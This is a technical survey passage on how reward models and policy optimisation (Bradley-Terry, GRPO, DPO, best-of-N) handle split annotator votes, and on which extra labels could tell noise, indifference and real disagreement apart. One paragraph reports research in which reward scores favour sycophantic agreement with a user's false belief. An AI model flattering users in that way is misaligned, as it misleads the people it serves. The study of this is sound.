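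In practice, they add one reward model at a time, train each to reduce the remaining error, and then adjust the weights. They built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average labels per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

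The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not from people. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function could, and the improvement levelled off at around six models. The models also ranked new responses differently from one another, and differed least on Reddit TL;DR.

The single reward function in this comparison always predicts 0% or 100%. A Bradley-Terry model can predict values in between, such as 70% from a margin of 0.85, and its error would be zero if it fitted every pair perfectly. The experiments therefore show that a few reward functions can reproduce a split vote, but not that they predict it better than an ordinary reward model would.

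Pairwise calibration also does not separate a split from noise or indifference. For the novel, half of the ensemble's weight should be on reward functions that score the blunt response higher, which accurately represents the annotators. But the votes on the recipe are just as even, and the definition allows no ties, so half of the weight must favor each version of the recipe too. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same votes, and they aim only for an ensemble that fits the votes.

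Such an ensemble could include a minority that doesn't exist. If 40% of annotators always rank three responses A-B-C and the rest pick at random, an ensemble with 70% of its weight on A-B-C and 30% on C-B-A matches the votes perfectly. The developer might then train a policy for the 30% who like C best, though no annotator consistently does. An ensemble can also understate a real minority. If 30% of annotators do rank the responses C-B-A and the rest rank them A-B-C, an ensemble with 40% of its weight on A-B-C and 60% spread evenly over all six possible rankings also fits, but it puts C first with a weight of only 20%.

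### Ordinal labels and corrections for individual raters

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict annotators' reports of preference strength, rather than turning those reports into required gaps or weights. In their most successful version, thresholds divide the range of margins into seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". The probability that an annotator's answer is at or below a given level is σ(t − m), where m is the margin and t is the threshold at the top of that level. The model learns the thresholds together with the scores.

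On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the new model's predictions of preference strength were off by 1.06 levels on average, compared with 1.73 for the best of three ordinary alternatives, with thresholds fitted after training. The new model was within one level of the right answer on 72.5% of pairs, while each alternative was that close on fewer than half.

On RewardBench, the ordinal model also ranked fewer pairs incorrectly than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (282 against 433), and its average margin in favour of the wrong response was smaller (0.50 against 3.83). The smaller margin may partly reflect a change of scale, because the training penalises large thresholds, which also tends to keep the scores small.

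These results concern calibration to the population, since all annotators share one set of thresholds. The labels could be used to separate indifference from disagreement, because annotators would rate the recipes about equal and give strong answers in both directions for the novel. But the model has only one margin per pair. In the symmetric version, both pairs would get a margin of zero, so the model would predict the same distribution over the seven answers for each.

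Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, works on individual calibration. People use a rating scale from 0 to 100 differently, so the method gives each rater j a personal conversion from the reward model's score r to a rating:

rating = αⱼ × r + βⱼ

The slope αⱼ stretches or compresses the scale, and the offset βⱼ shifts it. The method then moves each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, especially when that person's ratings give only a rough estimate. For 1,394 raters in PRISM, it reduced the typical error on held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%. On harm ratings from another dataset, PluriHarms, it reduced the error by 9.7%. Some of the improvement remained after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so part of it comes from learning how generously each person rates.

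The method did not change which response the model predicts a rater will prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it, because a positive slope never reverses the order of two scores. The Bradley-Terry log loss fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets. However, an offset shifts a rater's scores for both responses equally and cancels from the margin, so the slopes seem a likelier source.

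On the novel chapter, this correction could predict that one writer cares more about bluntness than another, but not that they want opposite things. If A has the higher shared score, the correction predicts that every rater with a positive slope will prefer A. The method in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, because it gives each annotator a positive reliability weight and treats differences between annotators as differences in expertise.

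Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace individual corrections. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the raters' corrections, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their offsets. A reward model could therefore be calibrated within each of these groups and still misjudge how individual members use the scale.

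## What happens when a policy is optimised on these margins

If the reward margin between two responses is exactly zero, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the margin is slightly above zero, the optimal policy may produce the higher-reward response almost every time, so a narrow majority of annotators can determine which of the two users nearly always see.

### From a margin to a policy

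Most of the literature writes β for the weight of the KL penalty in the policy's objective, which appeared earlier as τ. Suppose that only two responses, A and B, are possible. Let q be the probability that the policy writes A, q₀ the reference model's probability of writing A, and m the margin. Apart from a constant, the objective is

q × m − β × [q log(q / q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

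Its slope with respect to q is m minus β times the gap between the policy's log-odds and the reference model's. The slope is zero when

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + m/β

Taking exponentials of both sides gives

policy's odds of A over B = reference model's odds × exp(m/β)

The same formula holds for any two responses when many are possible. At m = 0 the exponential is 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. If the reference model writes gentle comments on novel chapters 90% of the time, so does the policy.

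*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. A 55% vote for A gives a margin of 0.2. With β = 0.05, optimising on that margin multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference model wrote A half the time, the optimised policy writes it about 98% of the time.

Since the best-fitting margin is the log-odds of the vote, exp(m/β) is the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the policy writes A if the reference model is equally likely to write A or B.

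| Share of labels for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the policy matches the split in annotators' votes. As β approaches zero, it comes to write only the highest-scoring response, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

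A margin of exactly zero is also unlikely. With 100 labels from an evenly divided population, the standard error is 0.2, so about a third of the time chance alone produces a margin large enough for the policy to write one of the two responses at least 98% of the time. Even with 10,000 labels, a margin one standard error from zero moves the policy from 50% to 60%.

Real prompts have many possible responses, so the policy's overall style depends on more than average scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that optimisation makes a kind of response more common if its average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the other responses. A few very high scores can dominate this average. Suppose scores for blunt and gentle comments are normally distributed with the same mean, so the average margin between the styles is zero, but the standard deviation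 is 0.10 for blunt comments and 0.05 for gentle ones. If β = 0.05 and the reference model writes both styles equally often, the optimised policy writes blunt comments 82% of the time.

All these figures describe the best possible policy. Training may stop before reaching it, and one network has to handle every prompt, so real policies can be less extreme.

### Methods that ignore the size of a margin

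Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, which means drawing N responses from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. If the model writes A half the time and B half the time, and A scores higher, best-of-N selects A unless all N draws are B, which has a probability of 0.5^N. It therefore selects A 94% of the time with four draws and 99.6% with eight, whether the margin is 0.001 or 5. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the responses.

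Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can discard the size of a margin during training. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In its original form, the strength of the push is

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

When GRPO samples two responses, it subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Each score is half the margin from the average, and the standard deviation is also half the margin, so the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other −1, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Their analysis implies that with β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library, a balanced reference model becomes a policy that writes the higher-scoring response 98% of the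 time, however small the margin. Under the ordinary KL-regularised formula with the same β, a margin of 0.01 would give only 56%.

Larger groups have a similar problem, because doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case from recommendation, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, that single vote has as much influence as a unanimous choice. One training run with such rewards diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, worked normally.

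When people don't care which response they get, the true difference in reward is small and most of the measured difference is error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then enlarges this error to the same size as a real difference. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bradley-Terry rewards with and without the division. Removing it raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, but hardly restored variety. On prompts with many good answers, the model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers before this training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 2.28 after GRPO without the division.

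Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model but inherits the same margins. It turns the policy formula around, so that the margin becomes

m = β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss on a pair is again lowest when m equals the log-odds of the vote, so a 55% vote leads to the same 98% policy at β = 0.05.

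In practice, DPO may be worse than a reward model at ordering responses. When Shirali and colleagues trained DPO on their relabelled HH-RLHF data, the policy's implied ordering agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the reward model. Training only on unanimous choices raised DPO's figure to 71.7%.

### The cost under each cause

The same policy can be harmless, helpful or unfair, depending on why the annotators split. The table assumes a balanced reference model and β = 0.05.

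| Case | Margin of 0 (50% vote) | Margin of 0.2 (55% vote for A) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe: nobody cares | No user loses anything | No user loses anything |
| Calculation: A is correct | Wrong answer half the time | Wrong answer 2% of the time |
| Novel: two firm groups | Everyone gets the unwanted style half the time | The larger group gets it 2% of the time, the smaller group 98% |

For the recipe, the only loss is variety. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a writer who has no strong preference between two synonyms. If slightly more labels favour one, the policy will use it nearly every time. Millions of responses would start to sound alike, though no reader of a single response would mind.

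If annotators guess on the calculation, the margin is zero and the policy stays as unreliable as the reference model, whereas careful labels would have taught it to give the right answer. If even a slight majority of the labels are right, the developer wants optimisation to amplify the margin, because this works like a majority vote and removes the errors.

Optimisation amplifies errors in reward scores that favour the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues added a user's false belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreement more often on these prompts and less often on the others. The researchers did not examine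 the labels, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bias in the scores came from annotators.

For the novel, half of the users reject whichever response the policy writes. When the vote moves from 50% to 55%, the overall share of unwanted responses falls from 50% to 45%, but nearly all of them now go to users in the smaller group. If one of these users asks again, they will almost certainly get the same unwanted style.

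A developer can make the policy less extreme, but the right amount depends on why the annotators' votes were split. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to the reference model and one that rewards variety. If the weight on variety is 1, the policy writes each response roughly in proportion to its votes. That would be a reasonable way to serve both groups in the novel example, but if 60% of annotators got a calculation right, the policy would give the wrong answer 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when they increased the weight on variety too far, and they suggest noise in the labels as one reason. They trained on HH-RLHF, in which annotators disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random.

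### A compromise that loses the vote

So far the policy has had to choose between A and B. Suppose there is a third response, C, that everyone finds fairly good:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 20% of users | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | −1.8 | 2.0 |

If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the larger group prefers A to C with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and someone in the smaller group with probability σ(−5) = 0.007. The pooled share for A is

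0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586

So A wins about 59% of the votes against C, although C has the higher average utility. The larger group gains 1 from getting A instead of C, and the smaller group loses 5. The size of that loss hardly affects the vote, because someone who loses 5 already votes against A more than 99% of the time, and losing 50 would barely change that.

The margin of A over C is 0.35 if the reward model fits this pair exactly. If it trains equally on all three pairs, the margin is 0.19, because no single set of scores fits all the votes. Even then, with β = 0.05 and a reference model that writes each response equally often, the policy writes A about 98% of the time. The smaller group nearly always gets a response worth −3 to them, although another response is worth 2 to everyone.

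The example doesn't depend on exact group sizes. With the same utilities, A wins the vote but has the lower average utility whenever the larger group makes up between 68% and 83% of the population. Above 83%, A also has the higher average utility.

Preferring C to A for its higher average utility assumes that utilities are comparable between people, so that a loss of 5 for one person outweighs gains of 1 for four others. Choices alone can't establish this. In the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a larger difference in utility, but some people may choose more consistently because they are more careful or decisive. If each unit for the smaller group were worth half a unit for the larger one, A would average 2.1 and C only 1.8. A developer who rejects such comparisons could still choose C because both groups value it positively.

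A compromise is not always better, either. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry training tends to favour broadly acceptable responses because it ranks by Borda count, and that critics say this voting rule rewards blandness. In Shirali and colleagues' example of three summaries, the medium one has the lowest average utility but scores 0.013 above the others. With β = 0.05 and a balanced reference model, the policy produces it 39% of the time, whereas a policy trained on average utility would almost never do so. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring draw however small its lead, so with eight draws it returns the medium summary 96% of the time.

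Part of the loss is unavoidable with anonymous comparisons. Distortion measures this loss as the factor by which, in the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds the policy's. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator's log-odds of choosing one response over another are η times the difference in utility. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η. Any method that uses one comparison per annotator has a distortion of at least about η/2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit when the sampling of the compared responses is correlated.

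Nash learning from human feedback reaches the η/2 bound. It trains a policy to win as many votes as possible against any other policy, without first turning the votes into scores. But A beats both other responses here, so without a KL penalty the trained policy would still produce A every time and never C.

### The defence of a zero margin

When two groups of equal size want opposite things and the developer can't tell which group a user belongs to, a single policy has to serve both. The votes give no reason to favour either group, as a positive or negative margin would. A margin of zero is therefore fair when one reward model has to score responses for everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better than a personalised one where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

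*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives this defence a formal basis. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model meets the same mix of prompts in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model that chooses between responses with the probabilities predicted by Bradley-Terry has the same average effect on each person as one that draws a random annotator for every prompt and follows that annotator's choice. In such a lottery, each person's influence is proportional to how often they label, and if annotators choose consistently, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

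The defence holds when β is 1 and the reference model is balanced, because the policy then behaves like this lottery. But with β = 0.05, the policy is much closer to majority rule, so even if it is fair at a 50% vote, it isn't at 55%. A zero margin also preserves any bias in the reference model. If the reference model is gentle 90% of the time, writers who want bluntness get the wrong style 90% of the time, even though they are half the population.

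The policy could also ask the writer, "Do you want blunt or gentle comments?" instead of choosing a side. That question would serve both groups well, but asking about the order of two sentences in a pancake recipe would only be annoying. Both pairs have a margin of zero, so the policy can't learn from the margin when to ask. The developer would have to include clarifying questions among the responses that annotators compare, or use other information to decide when they are worthwhile.

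A response like C may also be available, and annotators could help find it if the interface let them accept several responses. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted response B slightly more often than A (220 times against 212), but A won far more prompts when only one response could win. Ties may explain much of this difference, because they are common with three judges per response and the rule for breaking them can favour one position. The researchers did not train a policy, so the study doesn't show whether users would be happier with widely accepted responses.

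Personalisation avoids the choice by giving each group what it wants. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why personalisation may be hard to add after training. When a developer trains a policy on one weighting of qualities such as helpfulness and style, with a weak KL penalty, the policy concentrates on the responses that are best under that weighting. For a user whose weighting favours a different response, the policy does worse than a method that selects among varied responses once the user's weights are known.

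Gains from personalisation can be small in experiments. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) grouped users by their profiles and compared each reward with past rewards for the same group, instead of with the other responses in the sample. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of four films a user would watch next. Accuracy was 65.77% with their method and 63.79% with ordinary GRPO. These are averages over all users, so they don't show whether small groups benefited. The reward came from users' film histories, so there were no split votes to interpret.

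The most serious objection to relying on the vote is that people's stakes are unequal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery among annotators can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average utility. The worst case is a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority with a weak preference the other way. They did not generally find this pattern in their data. They suggest setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximising the average within that limit. This requires knowing how strongly each person feels, which anonymous votes don't reveal.

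### Experiments on majorities and minorities

The clearest demonstration of a majority taking over comes from Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of human answers. The goal was for the model to give each answer as often as people do. The model sampled two answers to each question, and each answer earned twice the share of people who had given it, minus 1 if the two answers were the same.

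On average, this reward is highest when the model matches the human distribution. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and because both answers receive the same penalty, it cancels. Only the difference in popularity remains, so the model learns to give the most popular answer every time. The researchers predicted this before the run. The squared distance between the model's answers and people's answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 afterwards. When they instead credited each answer with its effect on the pair's total reward, the distance fell to 0.08.

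The formulas also show that the result depends on group size. If people split 55/45 between two answers, GRPO with this reward ends up giving the more popular answer 100% of the time with groups of two and 62% of the time with groups of eight. The corrected method gives it 55% of the time. The experiment shows that optimisation can erase a minority opinion even if the reward represents it correctly. However, it doesn't use a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the developer already knows the distribution of opinion.

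Shirali and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which a policy settles on a middle option. In a small simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle, three equally common types of user had different favourites, spaced ten steps apart. The average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO preferred responses near the middle one. A correction that uses pairs of labels from the same person moved the policy towards the outer favourites.

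Some methods try to protect the minority directly. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off. In the compromise example, it would choose C. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested it on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. The minority's scores fell as its share of the population shrank, and the method needed a minority of about 20% to come close to parity. With fewer labels, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to protect it. The paper's own method learns what the groups have in common from all the data, and it improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. Both methods require each annotator's group to be known or inferred.

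Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of preferences to each of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, then calculated how well off each person would be under different policies. Some people were worse off under pooled RLHF than if the model had chosen between the responses at random, and the same was true under the policy with the highest average welfare. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average, mostly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

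These experiments measure survey answers, film reviews, simulated choices and agreement with false factual beliefs. None tests severe or large-scale harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues also analysed preferences about who should receive a kidney, but they calculated welfare from fitted preferences and did not observe patients' outcomes.

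## Which extra labels can separate the cases

When annotators are anonymous and must choose one response from each pair, their labels show only how the overall vote on that pair split. To learn why it split, a developer has to change the labelling task, for example by showing some annotators the same pair twice, letting them decline to choose, or recording how long they take.

### Asking the same person twice

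Guessers often contradict themselves when they see a pair again, while people with firm preferences don't. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact identity:

disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

Each term on the left is the probability that two labels on the same pair differ, and τ measures persistent disagreement as the variance of annotators' leans.

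An annotator with lean l chooses A with probability (1 + l)/2 and B with probability (1 − l)/2. Two independent answers from this person differ with probability 2 × (1 + l)/2 × (1 − l)/2, which equals (1 − l²)/2. The population average of l² is μ² + τ, so the average probability that two answers from the same annotator differ is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Answers from two different annotators differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2, which is higher by τ/2.

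Suppose two annotators disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and annotators who see it twice change their answer 32% of the time. The gap is 8 percentage points, so τ is 0.16. A disagreement rate of 40% implies a pooled vote of about 72% to 28%, for which τ could be as high as 0.8. Most of the disagreement on this pair therefore comes from annotators who answer inconsistently.

τ is a variance, so it doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Two different populations can both have these rates. In one, half the people choose A 92% of the time and the other half choose it 52% of the time, so nobody prefers B. In the other, 7% always choose B and everyone else chooses A 78% of the time. A developer could tell these apart by asking each person three times, because a third answer helps measure how skewed the distribution of leans is.

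When annotators label the same pair again, none of them change their answer on the novel chapter, but they change it half the time on the recipe and the calculation. Repeat labels can therefore separate the novel chapter from the other two cases, but not the recipe from the calculation.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

A "neither" button can separate indifference from noise. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, the share of annotators who press it is α, the non-binary mass, and μ is still the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. Everyone would press the button in the recipe example, but the hurried annotators in the calculation example would still pick a side unless they admitted that they were guessing. The button also removes the need to assume that people without a preference choose A or B with equal probability.

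The button doesn't identify τ, so a developer may also need repeat labels. The table uses the four earlier populations that each produce a 70/30 vote. In all of them, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time.

| Population | Same annotator changes a forced choice | Annotator picks "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0% | 0% |
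| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 42% | 60% |

Two populations have the same value in each column, but the two columns together distinguish all four. A developer could also offer the button on both occasions. The same labels would then give μ, τ and α, and show whether the same people decline each time.

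A single button can combine annotators who find two responses equally good with those who think the responses can't be compared. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such a button gives only the two groups' total share, while separate buttons give each group's share. The difference matters because a tie may need no action, while an annotator who can't compare two responses might need a clearer prompt.

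They also tested these labels by simulating a developer who chose among three treatments for 360 pairs. For 120 pairs, τ and α were both 0.02 and the right action was to denoise, which means treating the split as error. For another 120, τ was 0.35 and the right action was to personalise. For the rest, α was 0.35 and the right action was to ask for more information or abstain. The pooled votes were the same in each group. A rule based on repeats could identify the pairs to personalise but not those where the developer should ask or abstain, while a rule based on the "neither" button could identify the latter but not the former. Only a rule that used both kinds of label could recover all three actions.

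This outcome was partly built in, because the rules that used one kind of label could choose only two of the three actions.

### What repeats can't show

An annotator who picks A 80% of the time may have a weak preference for it, or may strongly prefer it but click the wrong response one time in five. Either way, the lean toward A is 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), and two labels from the same person on the same pair differ 32% of the time. Repeated labels alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though better labelling conditions would help only with the misclicks.

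A stable misunderstanding also looks like a stable value in repeated labels. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently and they would disagree with each other, even if they would agree once they understood the question the same way. To detect this, the paper suggests interviewing annotators or testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether a question works differently for different groups. The same confusion could arise with the calculation. If half of the annotators had learned the same wrong rule of arithmetic, they would choose B every time, and the repeats would look just like those for the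 novel.

The identity also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their lean. People who remember what they chose may simply choose it again. If they do so on a fraction c of repeats, the estimate of persistent disagreement becomes

τ + c × (1 − μ² − τ)

For the recipe, τ is 0, but if people repeated 40% of their answers from memory, the estimate would be 0.4. The developer might then personalise the order of sentences in pancake recipes. A longer delay means people repeat fewer answers from memory, but it also gives them time to change their real opinions, which lowers the estimate.

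The order of the responses on the screen can also distort repeat labels. Suppose annotators with no preference always click the response on the left, and the interface randomizes the order for each person. If it keeps that order for the repeat, these annotators never change their answer and seem to hold firm views. If it always reverses the order, they always change their answer, and the estimate of τ falls below zero. Drawing a new random order each time avoids both errors.

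### How consistently people answer

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions months apart and found that, on several issues, they were essentially random.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measures how often people repeat their own preferences between language model responses. Participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 (68%).

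| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% were not all reversals, because people could also answer "about the same". They did so in 148 of 821 judgements (18%) in the main data. Someone who gave that answer equally often but otherwise chose at random would prefer the same response again about 41% of the time, so the participants were more consistent than chance but far from reliable. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors, even treating the 75 comparisons as independent when they came from just ten people.

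The study can't provide an estimate of τ because participants judged pairs made from their own queries, so there was no disagreement between annotators to measure. The researchers also selected pairs where personal information substantially changed the response, so ties might be more common among ordinary pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, using ratings on a 100-point scale instead of comparisons. They took pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper's main result is 19.9%, but an appendix gives about 55% for a much larger set of pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the true rate is unclear.

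Some of these differences were reasonable. PluriHarms participants rated how harmful each prompt was, and four of the seven prompt pairs in the analysis differed in ways that should affect the ratings. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

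PRISM also includes cases where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These labels are interpretations based on the content. The 44 cases don't show how often people give the same rating again, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps.

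In PluriHarms, removing the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The filter compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random sets of that person's ratings varied. It did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who carefully gives mild prompts low ratings and severe prompts high ones can therefore look inconsistent.

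The filter also changes whose standards determine the labels. Annotators below the median on this measure gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 classifications flipped when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. The choice of annotators affects the majority label, but these results don't show that the removed annotators lacked stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

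To estimate τ, a developer needs to measure both how much people disagree with each other and how much they disagree with themselves on the same items. Zhang and colleagues measured the first and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured the second, but they used different pairs, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, report both in a small study, but their annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which was better.

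Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of responses from 1 to 5, with three annotators per pair. They gave separate ratings for overall similarity, meaning and form. Each annotator also rated three pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and all 24 repeat ratings on each scale were within one point of the original. Ratings by two different people were that close in 78% of comparisons for overall similarity, 82% for meaning and 84% for form.

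The annotators therefore seem to have had somewhat different but stable standards of similarity. Memory may have helped them repeat their ratings, because as few as 12 other items separated a pair from its repeat. The identity for τ applies to choices between two options, so it doesn't directly convert these ratings into a value of τ. The study shows that stable disagreement can come from how people apply a scale, even when they aren't asked which response they prefer.

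### How many labels each design needs

Estimating τ reliably for a single pair takes many people. If n people each answer twice, the vote is even and τ is near zero, the standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 people. In the example with rates of 40% and 32%, a τ of 0.16 would be two standard errors above zero with about 100 people. Estimating α is easier, since 100 labels collected with a "neither" button give a standard error of at most 0.05.

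Saravanan and colleagues also derive how many labels guarantee the right action. For a 95% chance of classifying all 360 of their simulated pairs correctly, the formula requires, for each pair, about 20,000 repeated answers, 81,000 anonymous labels and 1,300 labels with a "neither" button. These are worst-case numbers, and far fewer labels would usually be enough. But even with 64 repeats per pair, the most they simulated, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so roughly 15% of the pairs that needed denoising would appear to need personalisation.

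With few labels, the simplest estimate of τ is also biased downward, because it subtracts the square of the estimated μ, and that square is too large on average. For an evenly split pair with four anonymous labels, the estimate is too low by 0.25 on average. A simple correction removes the bias.

An average over a whole dataset needs far fewer labels per pair. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs gets two labels from one person and one from another, and the disagreement rates are again 32% and 40%. The standard error of the average τ is then roughly 0.04, so the developer can be confident that some disagreement is persistent. They wouldn't know which pairs it came from, but with enough labels they could calculate a separate average for each topic, such as feedback on fiction.

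Repeats can also identify annotators who answer erratically. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget. But the example has 10,000 items, so each item has only one annotator. This design would measure how consistent each annotator is, but to estimate τ, the developer would have to pay for more than one annotator to rate some of the items.

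### Response times

Labelling software can record how long each choice takes without extra work for annotators. Psychologists have found that people usually choose faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that, given this regularity, response times can reveal which option has the higher average utility, even without assumptions about how the random part of utility is distributed.

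Suppose someone prefers response A by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and response B by 3 units on the other 40%. They usually choose A, even though they prefer B by 0.6 units on average. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out by assuming that the random variation in preference is symmetric. Response times offer a way to check that assumption. Stronger preferences tend to produce quicker choices, so this person should choose B more quickly than A.

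Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that take no longer than t. The theorem states that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition requires people to have chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit. The example fails because the choices of B come first. When the vote is even, A meets the condition only if choices of B are at least as slow as choices of A throughout the distribution, so response times could favour one response even when the margin is zero.

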